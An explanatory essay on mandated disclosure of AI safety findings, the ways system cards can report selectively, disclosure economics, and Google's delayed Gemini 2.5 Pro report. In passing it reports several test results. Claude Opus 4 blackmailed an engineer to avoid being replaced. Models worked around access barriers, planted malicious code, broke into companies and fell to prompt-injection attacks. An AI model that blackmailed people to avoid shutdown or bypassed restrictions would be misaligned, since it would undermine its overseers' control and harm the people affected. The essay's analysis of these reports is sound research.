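# Mandated disclosure of AI safety findings and the risk of selective self-reporting

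## Safety findings, system cards and the ways a report can be selective

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the large AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and test each one for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing it. A safety finding is a result of that testing or something the developer learns once people are using the model. It may concern what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work.

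Until recently, developers chose whether to publish such findings. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) to publish certain safety information, and the European Union introduced a code of practice under which developers report to a regulator. Testing has changed less. Much of it still happens inside the companies, according to Kumari's November 2026 article *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. So a company usually designs and runs the tests of its own product, writes up the results and chooses what to publish.

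This arrangement carries a risk of selective reporting, where the choice of which tests to run, which results to publish, or when and how to publish them gives readers a better picture than the full record would. Selective reporting is different from faking results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives examples of both from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data for its diesel cars, and tobacco companies relied heavily on flawed research and on choosing which scientists to fund.

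### What developers test

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure how much harm a model could help someone do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions. Others are human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic uses the results to place the model in a risk tier, a level of capability that calls for stated safeguards. It judged that Opus 5.5 had reached the tier for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the next tier, for help with novel ones. Such judgements are often uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out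 that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Developers look for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a habit of working around restrictions. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, partway through a simulated office task. It should respect the barrier rather than look for a way around it. The failure rate, meaning the share of attempts in which a model shows the unwanted behaviour, was 64% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 19% for Astra.

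Developers also attack their own safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, and meant to turn the model against its user. Gray Swan, an outside firm, tried 1,810 injection attacks on Astra. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attempts matters because the same model would look safer if the figure were for a single attempt.

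### What a system card contains and who writes it

Most of these results reach the public in a system card, which some developers call a model card. In it, the developer describes a model and its safety tests at release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces the format to a 2019 proposal for a short document to accompany a trained model, and notes that Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages.

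A typical recent system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on training data, harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, factual errors and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). But there is no common format, and the survey *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found major differences in scope and depth between developers. OpenAI's GPT-5 card covered attacks by outside testers at length, while Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 discussed interpretability studies and even the model's welfare. Google split its account of Gemini 3 Pro between a brief model card and a separate safety report, as Samadi points out, so someone who finds only the card misses most of the reasoning. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover its models together.

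The developer writes the system card and runs most of the tests in-house, though outside bodies contribute some. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes how Anthropic reviewed that model: one team evaluated specific capabilities, another criticised its work, the case went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive decided. McCaslin and colleagues describe testers working under intense time pressure to meet commercial release schedules, which raises the risk of errors and misjudgements. Some gaps in a card will therefore result from haste alone.

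The cards also contain some unfavorable findings. OpenAI's Astra card includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 attempts where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra planted malicious code in simulated open-source software that was not part of the exercise.

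### From a test to a published claim

A short entry in the same card, "Broken Search Tool", shows how a test result becomes a claim. Testers give the model a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. An attempt counts as a failure if the model's final message does not acknowledge the problem. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions it uses in its products to discourage deception, to see the model's baseline behaviour. Alongside a chart, OpenAI gives the result in one sentence: GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer.

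A ratio omits the underlying rates, so ten to one could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. Anyone deciding whether to rely on Astra for research wants to know which, but can't tell from the sentence. The entry on access barriers is better because it gives both rates. The card's overview includes the search test only as part of a broader claim, that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", which also rests on other tests and on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

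Samadi finds the same pattern across eight documents from four developers. The developer reduces its evidence to scores, charts and labels, links those to a named company policy, and concludes that release is acceptable. Detail can be lost even when every step is honest. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to keep the details a reader needs to check a result, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty around the score.

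### Seven forms of selective reporting

A report can mislead in at least seven ways without containing a false sentence. Most of the examples here come from developers' own disclosures. They illustrate these patterns and are not evidence of bad faith.

1. The developer does not run the test. OpenAI noticed internally that its agents sometimes contact other agents working for the same user, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that none of its published measurements capture this.
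2. The developer, or an outside tester with limited access, runs the test weakly. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days with Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.
3. The developer leaves the result out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and has not done so, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports.
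4. The developer publishes late. Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
5. The result concerns a different version of the model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model released as Claude Mythos 5.2, as thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes. The early version was stronger at AI research than the released one, so in this case the difference erred towards caution.
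6. The developer summarises the result without numbers. In the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved", and a reader who stops there does not learn by how much.
7. The developer redacts the result. The contents list of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 includes the line "[Appendix redacted]".

Weak testing is probably the hardest of these to spot, because the reported number is true. The UK AISI exercise shows how much test conditions can change a result. When the testers changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra's attacks fell from 60 in 499 attempts (about 12%) to 2 in 500 (0.4%). OpenAI included both figures in the Astra card, but the card would still have been accurate with only the lower one.

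Reasoning effort is another such condition. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest setting because most people use the model that way. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit. This seems sensible, since reversing the settings could make a dangerous model look safe. In a related example, McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers have reported dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards already applied, so readers learn little about what happens once someone finds a jailbreak.

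Safety results can be hard to apply when the tested version of a model differs from the one people use, even if the developer discloses the difference. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that the standard safety tests were run on Mythos. Developers also change models after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model currently on offer is the one described in the safety document.

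### Honest omission, and why it looks the same from outside

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help others who try the same thing, and some details are trade secrets. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic says it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text whose publication would bring no matching public benefit. The second category requires much more judgement, and the company making that judgement benefits from secrecy.

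Tests also go wrong, and publishing a result known to be invalid would mislead people too. While revising its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic re-ran eleven problems after removing leaked answers, and the model still got eight right. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark in September 2026 after finding a misconfiguration, and retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. It also removed a metric comparison chart from the section on how often the model reasons about being graded or monitored, saying this was "to reduce confusion". That may well be the only reason, but a reader who sees only the change log cannot tell whether OpenAI removed the chart because it was confusing or because its contents were unwelcome.

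An omission is selective if the developer would have disclosed the same item had it been flattering. Outsiders can almost never observe this. A missing test result looks the same in a system card whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and hid the result, and a redaction looks the same whether it covers dangerous instructions or an embarrassing finding. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed the candour of the company's August 2026 report and was moderately reassured by it, on the presumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

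After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, US congressman Greg Casar pressed it for details. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Without those answers, readers cannot tell whether three is the full count or the count within a chosen sample.

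An outside reviewer with confidential access helps with part of the problem. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show sensitive details to an independent body and print its statement in the report. Anthropic has done something close to this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of the February 2026 risk report that included five passages missing from the public text. METR could therefore judge whether the missing passages affected the report's conclusions. Even with this access, a reviewer has little evidence about tests the developer never ran or never mentioned. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and treats this as a difficulty with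 any scheme that relies on information from the regulated party.

### Promise, statute and code

Three kinds of rule now affect what a developer publishes. The oldest is the voluntary promise, which the developer writes and can change. OpenAI has said that it will publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, and Anthropic has said that it will release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". Companies also report on their own progress, as Anthropic does on a public page about its voluntary commitments.

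A statute removes that freedom for the items it lists. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented it as the first transparency requirement in the United States for the largest AI companies. The law does not prescribe specific tests. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies, which hold much of the expertise, are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to check the claims. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own published safety framework, so a promise in that framework can become enforceable by the state.

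Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use adherence to it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code details the Act's general duties on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall observe that such frameworks often impose duties when a model undergoes a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining either word, which leaves the developer to decide, at least at first, whether a changed model needs a new report.

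## Why a developer may test less or report less

The economists Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that sellers will disclose almost everything about their products even if no law requires it, because buyers expect whatever a seller withholds to be bad. If this held for AI, SB 53 would be mostly unnecessary. Later models show when the argument fails, and some show that a duty to disclose can leave the public knowing less than before.

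### What silence tells a reader

Suppose every developer has tested its model, and the safety scores are spread evenly from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent). A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie, and it wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible. If everyone stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those developers have published, the average among the silent ones is 0.25, and everyone between 0.25 and 0.5 has a reason to publish too. The average then drops to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer is silent.

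Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how unravelling fails when some sellers have nothing to disclose. Say that a developer has a test result only with probability q, and that readers can't tell an untested model from a hidden result. Let t be the score that readers assume for a silent developer. A developer with a result above t publishes it, and one with a result below t hides it. The silent group then has two parts: untested developers (a share 1 − q of the total, with an average score of 1/2) and developers hiding a result (a share q·t, with an average of t/2). Readers' assumption has to match the true average of the whole group:

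t = [(1 − q)/2 + q·t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q·t]

This rearranges to q·t²/2 + (1 − q)·t − (1 − q)/2 = 0, with these solutions:

| Chance of having a result (q) | Silence threshold (t) | Developers who stay silent | Share of the silent who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

At q = 0.5, a developer whose model scores 0.2 says nothing, and readers credit it with 0.41, about twice its actual score. This hurts developers that haven't tested, because readers also assume 0.41 for their models, which average 0.5. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes the firms that hide results as riding on the coattails of the firms that have none. Hiding becomes harder as q rises, because readers grow more suspicious of silence. But even at q = 0.99, a developer with a very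 bad result can pass for one of the few that never ran the test.

For AI developers, q probably varies a lot from test to test. Everyone expects a leading developer to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, so a system card without that result looks suspicious. Outsiders are much less sure whether anyone has measured how often a company's agents contact one another. By Dye's reasoning, results are easiest to hide when they come from tests that outsiders didn't know to ask about. A public list of expected tests would therefore make hiding results harder, even if developers had no duty to publish them.

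Unravelling also fails when disclosure itself harms the discloser, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Silence may then mean either that the news is bad or only that disclosing it would be harmful, as Gilson explains in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*. Suppose again that every developer has a result, and that a developer loses 0.1 on the same scale by publishing. Developers below 0.2 now stay silent, because their average is 0.1, exactly what a developer at 0.2 would have left after publishing. Publishing might reveal a trade secret, help someone misuse the model, or bring a week of bad headlines. Gilson thinks the problem matters less where two parties can bargain face to face and sign a confidentiality agreement, and a developer can similarly show sensitive results to an outside reviewer.

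Bad news can come out even when disclosure costs are high. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which brings several of the classic models into one framework, finds that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead to systematic disclosure of unfavourable news. This may partly explain why system cards contain as much bad news as they do, although the paper is about disclosure in general.

This assumes that readers notice each gap and draw the right conclusion from it, but they often don't. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. For example, makers of healthier food use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of unhealthier food often do not. AI suppliers can likewise promote favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks, and the study's experimental market includes this kind of partial disclosure.

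Another assumption in the models is that readers can trust the results that developers publish. Brundage et al. (2026) warn that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

Another difference, which may be the most important, is who gets hurt. In the product-risk models it is the buyer, so buyers have a strong reason to penalize a seller for not disclosing risks. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the developer. Customers may, as citizens, care about such risks, but a developer will gain much less in the market from disclosing them than a carmaker gains from a good crash test.

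### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A law that makes developers publish whatever they find, meant to stop them from hiding bad results, may also give them a reason not to test. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that a seller will leave its product untested only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a disclosure law, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding something, so it may as well test and publish. With the law in force, buyers infer that a silent, law-abiding seller has not tested, and they assume its product is of average quality. The seller can therefore skip testing without being suspected of hiding a bad result.

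Using the earlier numbers, suppose testing costs money, the cost differs between developers, and exactly half of them find it worth paying when disclosure is voluntary. The test is then worth (1 − t)²/2, or about 0.17, to each developer, because the developer gains by publishing a good result and loses nothing by hiding a bad one. If the law requires developers to disclose their results, a developer that tests can expect a published score of 0.5 on average, which is also the score readers assume for a developer that does not test. The test is now worth nothing to developers, so any that have to pay for it stop testing. The share of developers whose results readers see falls from 29%, all with scores above 0.41, to zero.

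This case is extreme because the test only changes what readers think of the developer. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm can also adjust its price once it knows the risk, so a test still has some value to the firm under a mandate. That value is lower than under voluntary disclosure because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and buyers no longer treat a missing result as a bad sign. The public therefore gets full information from every test, but firms run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either regime can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. Their result shows that a mandate can reduce testing, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much a particular law would do so.

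It also rests on assumptions that fit AI unevenly:

- A firm does not know its product's risk until it pays for a test. (The authors say that some prior knowledge would not overturn the main conclusion.)
- A firm can prove its result to buyers, for instance through a reputable independent body.
- Buyers cannot see whether a firm has tested, but the state sometimes can, because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath.
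- The firm does not automatically pay for all the harm its product causes.
- The state does not regulate testing itself.

An AI developer also tests to find and fix faults. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, separates information that can raise the value of the thing for sale from information that only reveals its value in advance. A jailbreak test that leads to a better safeguard produces the first kind, so a developer has reason to run it whatever the disclosure rule.

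Shavell concluded that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. In his model, voluntary disclosure gives too strong an incentive to acquire information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that the case for a mandate relies on both sides knowing equally little at the start. When owners know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome. A developer that has watched a model through months of training usually does know more than buyers before it tests. The risk that a mandate will discourage testing therefore seems greatest when the developer already suspects a bad result and has no fix in mind.

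In principle, a duty to test as well as disclose would remove the problem. In the numerical example, this duty sets q to 1, and the threshold for silence falls to zero. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure too, but they doubt that it can, because regulators know too little. US rules require mattress manufacturers to test against a flame for 30 minutes, but not to test the smoke for toxicity. Bicycle makers have to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds and no heavier. Regulators have had decades to learn about mattresses, but AI models' abilities change with every release.

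A required test can also be uninformative. *Test Design*, a theoretical study of certification, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher standard for passing could make the market better informed. A statement that a model "has not reached" a risk tier is close to a pass/fail result on a standard the developer wrote. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes a related worry, "safetywashing", in which a company satisfies formal metrics that do little for actual safety. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to specify the test or check how it was done. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals and list seven policy options, including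 mandatory experimentation and moving risk assessment outside the company.

### Release races and lawsuits

Testing takes time, and a developer racing a competitor has little of it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can push firms to deploy too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are closely related, though firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which market structure and public policy help determine whether competing AI developers put speed or safety first. Both economic models are about when and how fast firms develop AI. Their link to reporting is an inference that a developer in a hurry will run fewer tests and have fewer findings to publish.

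The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it had cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o before a competitor's launch. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the model's launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed GPT-4o had passed. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, cites both the allegations and OpenAI's answer, which are pleadings and do not establish what happened.

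OpenAI used its published test results in the case as evidence of reasonable care, but unfavourable results would have helped the other side. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that investigates a risk can give plaintiffs evidence of what caused their injury and proof that it knew of the danger. That proof may expose the company to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as a punishment. He expects the incentive to avoid testing to be stronger for AI developers than for makers of drugs or cars, whose regulators give them a reason to test anyway.

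Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, may not solve the problem. It works fairly well in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Consumers know they will be compensated, so information about risk no longer affects demand, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. The firm still wants to know the risk because it has to set a price. But Ramakrishnan argues that plaintiffs still have to prove that the product caused the harm, and that this proof is worth even more to them under strict liability, so a company has more reason not to create it. Polinsky and Shavell's result also depends on victims collecting in full, but victims might not be able to identify the model that an attacker used, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer.

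Two proposals would change developers' liability to encourage testing and disclosure. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that harms someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) prefer safe harbours, which protect a company from some liability when it reports a risk. A safe harbour could also protect a developer that reports a danger and then deploys the model without fixing it. Extra damages avoid this problem, but they come after the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability will be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and let independent parties check that they do.

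### The penalty for candour

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its new model, Claude Opus 4, attempted blackmail. Testers gave the model the role of an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails indicating that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of test runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

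Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 explained that testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Given more options, the model tended to prefer milder measures, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The headlines mostly left this out. TechCrunch's headline said that the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline, and the BBC ran a similar one. Both articles said that the company in the test was fictional, but someone who read only the headline could easily have thought that the model had threatened a real engineer.

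A month later Anthropic published results from a similar experiment on sixteen models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The behaviour was clearly not peculiar to Claude. Anthropic had become associated with it largely because it had run the test and published the result. There is no evidence that the other developers had run the same test and withheld the results. A developer that never runs such a test avoids the headlines without having to hide anything, like Dye's untested seller.

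The story was still getting attention in February 2026, when a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussing the model's extreme reactions in tests drew 3.7 million views on X after the campaign group ControlAI shared it.

The coverage is still legitimate, because people outside the company should know when a model resorts to blackmail under pressure. But a frightening result can come from a more dangerous model or from a more thorough test, and headlines rarely make clear which. The harm to Anthropic from the attention is also hard to judge. The company kept publishing unfavourable findings, so it evidently considered the harm tolerable, but a competitor deciding whether to run its first test of this kind might judge differently.

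### Reasons to test and report anyway

Candour also earns trust, at least among people who read the documents closely, as thezvi's reaction to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report showed. Litigation can also harm a company's reputation, and that can hurt the company more than paying the damages. Ramakrishnan quotes Brian Fitzpatrick's book *The Conservative Case for Class Actions*, which mentions empirical studies that found that the risk of reputational harm from litigation deters more effectively than the financial penalties.

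Customers need some bad news to use a product safely. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a drug that people should take only with meals. They find that firms have an added incentive to acquire and disclose information when buyers can act on it, though firms would still hide a result that was bad enough. In AI, a business that knows how often prompt injection succeeds in getting a model to follow hidden instructions can decide whether to let the model read its email unsupervised. The business can do very little with a finding about novel biological weapons. Customer demand will therefore lead developers to disclose some kinds of safety findings but not others.

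The staff who run the tests are another kind of check, because they know what they found and may resign or speak out if the company hides the results. The lawsuits over GPT-4o rely partly on claims about what safety staff wanted before the launch. Ezell and Bucknall list protection for people who report risk information as a policy option.

Developers also have reason to fear being caught hiding results, since Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper inquired. In the numerical example, suppose half of developers have a result, and hiding one carries an expected penalty of 0.1 (the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage). The threshold below which developers hide results falls from 0.41 to about 0.32, so fewer bad results stay hidden. But the value of running the test also falls, from 0.17 to 0.13, because a developer that hides a bad result now risks a penalty it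 could have avoided by not testing.

### Whether a ban on misleading statements encourages silence

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. One objection is that this gives developers, who already had commercial reasons to avoid the subject, another reason to say less about it. If a court might later find a statement misleading, a cautious lawyer will advise making as few as possible, and an executive who would have spoken openly about the dangers in an interview may avoid discussing them.

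Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a company that risks a lawsuit if it fails to disclose bad news. They find that this risk crowds out positive disclosures, because investors can take silence as a good sign and the company has less need to announce good news. They also find that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to the market, so a fall in the number of statements is not always a loss. The result does not carry over directly to SB 53, because the company in the model risks a lawsuit for staying silent, whereas the objection to SB 53 is about the risk of speaking.

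The best reply to the objection is that SB 53 also requires developers to publish certain information. A company cannot avoid the ban on false statements by leaving out what the law requires, and the penalty should improve the required documents. The reply is weaker for interviews, podcasts and blog posts, which no law requires. Developers can also be vague in the required documents. An investigator can check a published failure rate of 3% and perhaps disprove it, but "markedly improved" is much harder to disprove. A developer worried about the ban may therefore publish everything the law requires but include fewer numbers.

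## Voluntary promises and late or missing reports: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

When Google, OpenAI and xAI released these three models between March and July 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had a law requiring developers to publish their safety findings. Critics therefore judged the companies by their voluntary promises, made at the White House in July 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those promises were worded more loosely than some of the accusations suggested.

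### What the companies promised to publish

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not part of that deal, but it was one of the sixteen original signatories of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table compares the two sets of promises. Its Seoul text comes from the copy in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, listed as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

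| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" |
| What to publish | A report covering safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing | "Public transparency" about how the company assesses and manages risk, and an explanation of any part that outsiders play |
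| By when | No date | No date for reports on models |
| Exceptions | Dangerous-capability evaluations that would be irresponsible to disclose | Information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" |

The word "current" in the White House text is ambiguous. The companies gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and other 2023 models as examples of the frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every leading model since. If it means the day of release, which seems the more natural reading, the promise covers only a model that beats everything already available, so a company can release a very capable second-best model without a report. The Seoul definition is slightly wider because it includes models that equal the best.

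Neither text sets a deadline for reporting on a model. The introduction to the White House document includes publishing test results in the duty to make products safe before releasing them. This suggests that the results should be published by release, but the promise itself includes no such deadline. At Seoul, the companies set a deadline only for their general safety frameworks, which they agreed to publish by the next summit, in France. They also agreed to assess risks before "deploying" a model, but didn't define "deploying".

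Fortune (2023) noted that the White House promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Seoul signatories said they should share details too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers who should get which information, and when.

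### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of the three cases, and it is the best documented.

- 25 March: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without a safety report. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, introduced it on behalf of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, as "our most intelligent AI model". It was available on a Google site for software developers and to paying users of the Gemini app. Within days, according to TIME, Google had opened it to all of the app's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.
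- 2 April: A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report, as Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out.
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because the release was "experimental". Google would publish a model card when the model went into production.
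- 16 April: Google published a short model card, 22 days after the release. It now called the model Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview.
- 28 April: Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added results from specific dangerous-capability tests.
- 9 May: Google updated the card again to cover a new version of the model.
- Late June: Google published a longer technical report, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.
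- 29 August: The campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

The first card contained very little about safety. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has five automated comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model two generations older. The new model broke Google's rules for text content 3.6 percentage points less often, for example, but Google published neither model's rate. Google listed dangerous-capability tests among its evaluations but gave no results, saying that a report on such tests was "coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager".

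The later results were much more informative. The May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares the model with the company's "critical capability levels", or risk tiers, in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research and deceiving overseers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of these levels, but in hacking it passed an early-warning threshold, which Google sets well below the level itself. Google thought that a model released in the next few months might reach the level, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. The public had none of this information for the first month after the model's release.

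These results don't look like something Google badly needed to hide. Haste or low priority explains the delay at least as well.

Even the longer card has a gap on chemical weapons. Google's own testers had experts assess the model's longer answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but not on chemistry, where they used multiple-choice questions. Google says its outside testers covered chemistry, but it reports only internal results in this part of the card. Readers therefore have no expert assessment of how far the model could help someone work through the steps of making a chemical weapon.

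The two editions also give different scores for the same model. In April, Google reported that the March version broke its rules on image content 4.2 points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, it reported an improvement of 0.8 points for images, while the improvement for text had grown from 3.6 to 7.0 points. Google says it had improved the tests and that the new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. Better tests are a good reason to update a card, but the changed scores mean readers should not put much weight on any one of these figures.

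### Had Google finished testing?

Bankston suggested that the April model card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had decided to withhold the results until the model's full release. The first explanation would be more serious, because the companies had promised in Seoul to assess risks before deployment.

Google has always said that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Its statement to Fortune mentioned two kinds of pre-release testing, "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which the April model card treats as separate categories from dangerous-capability tests. The same card supports Google's account, since it lists dangerous-capability tests among the evaluations that took place "prior to release". The May edition omits those words from the equivalent sentence, though this may only be an editorial change. Neither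 card gives dates for the tests.

A third explanation is that Google relied partly on tests of the previous model. In the May card, Google says the Gemini 2.0 results made it confident that the new model would probably stay below the critical levels. Google tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, and its early-warning thresholds are supposed to leave enough margin for models released between tests. The prediction turned out to be right, but Google's case for relying on the older results is weaker because it called the new model a big leap over the last one.

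### Google's defence and the wording of the promises

Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate", and said in August that it was fulfilling them, including those made in Seoul. Its arguments are about the type of release, the timing of the report and the involvement of outside testers.

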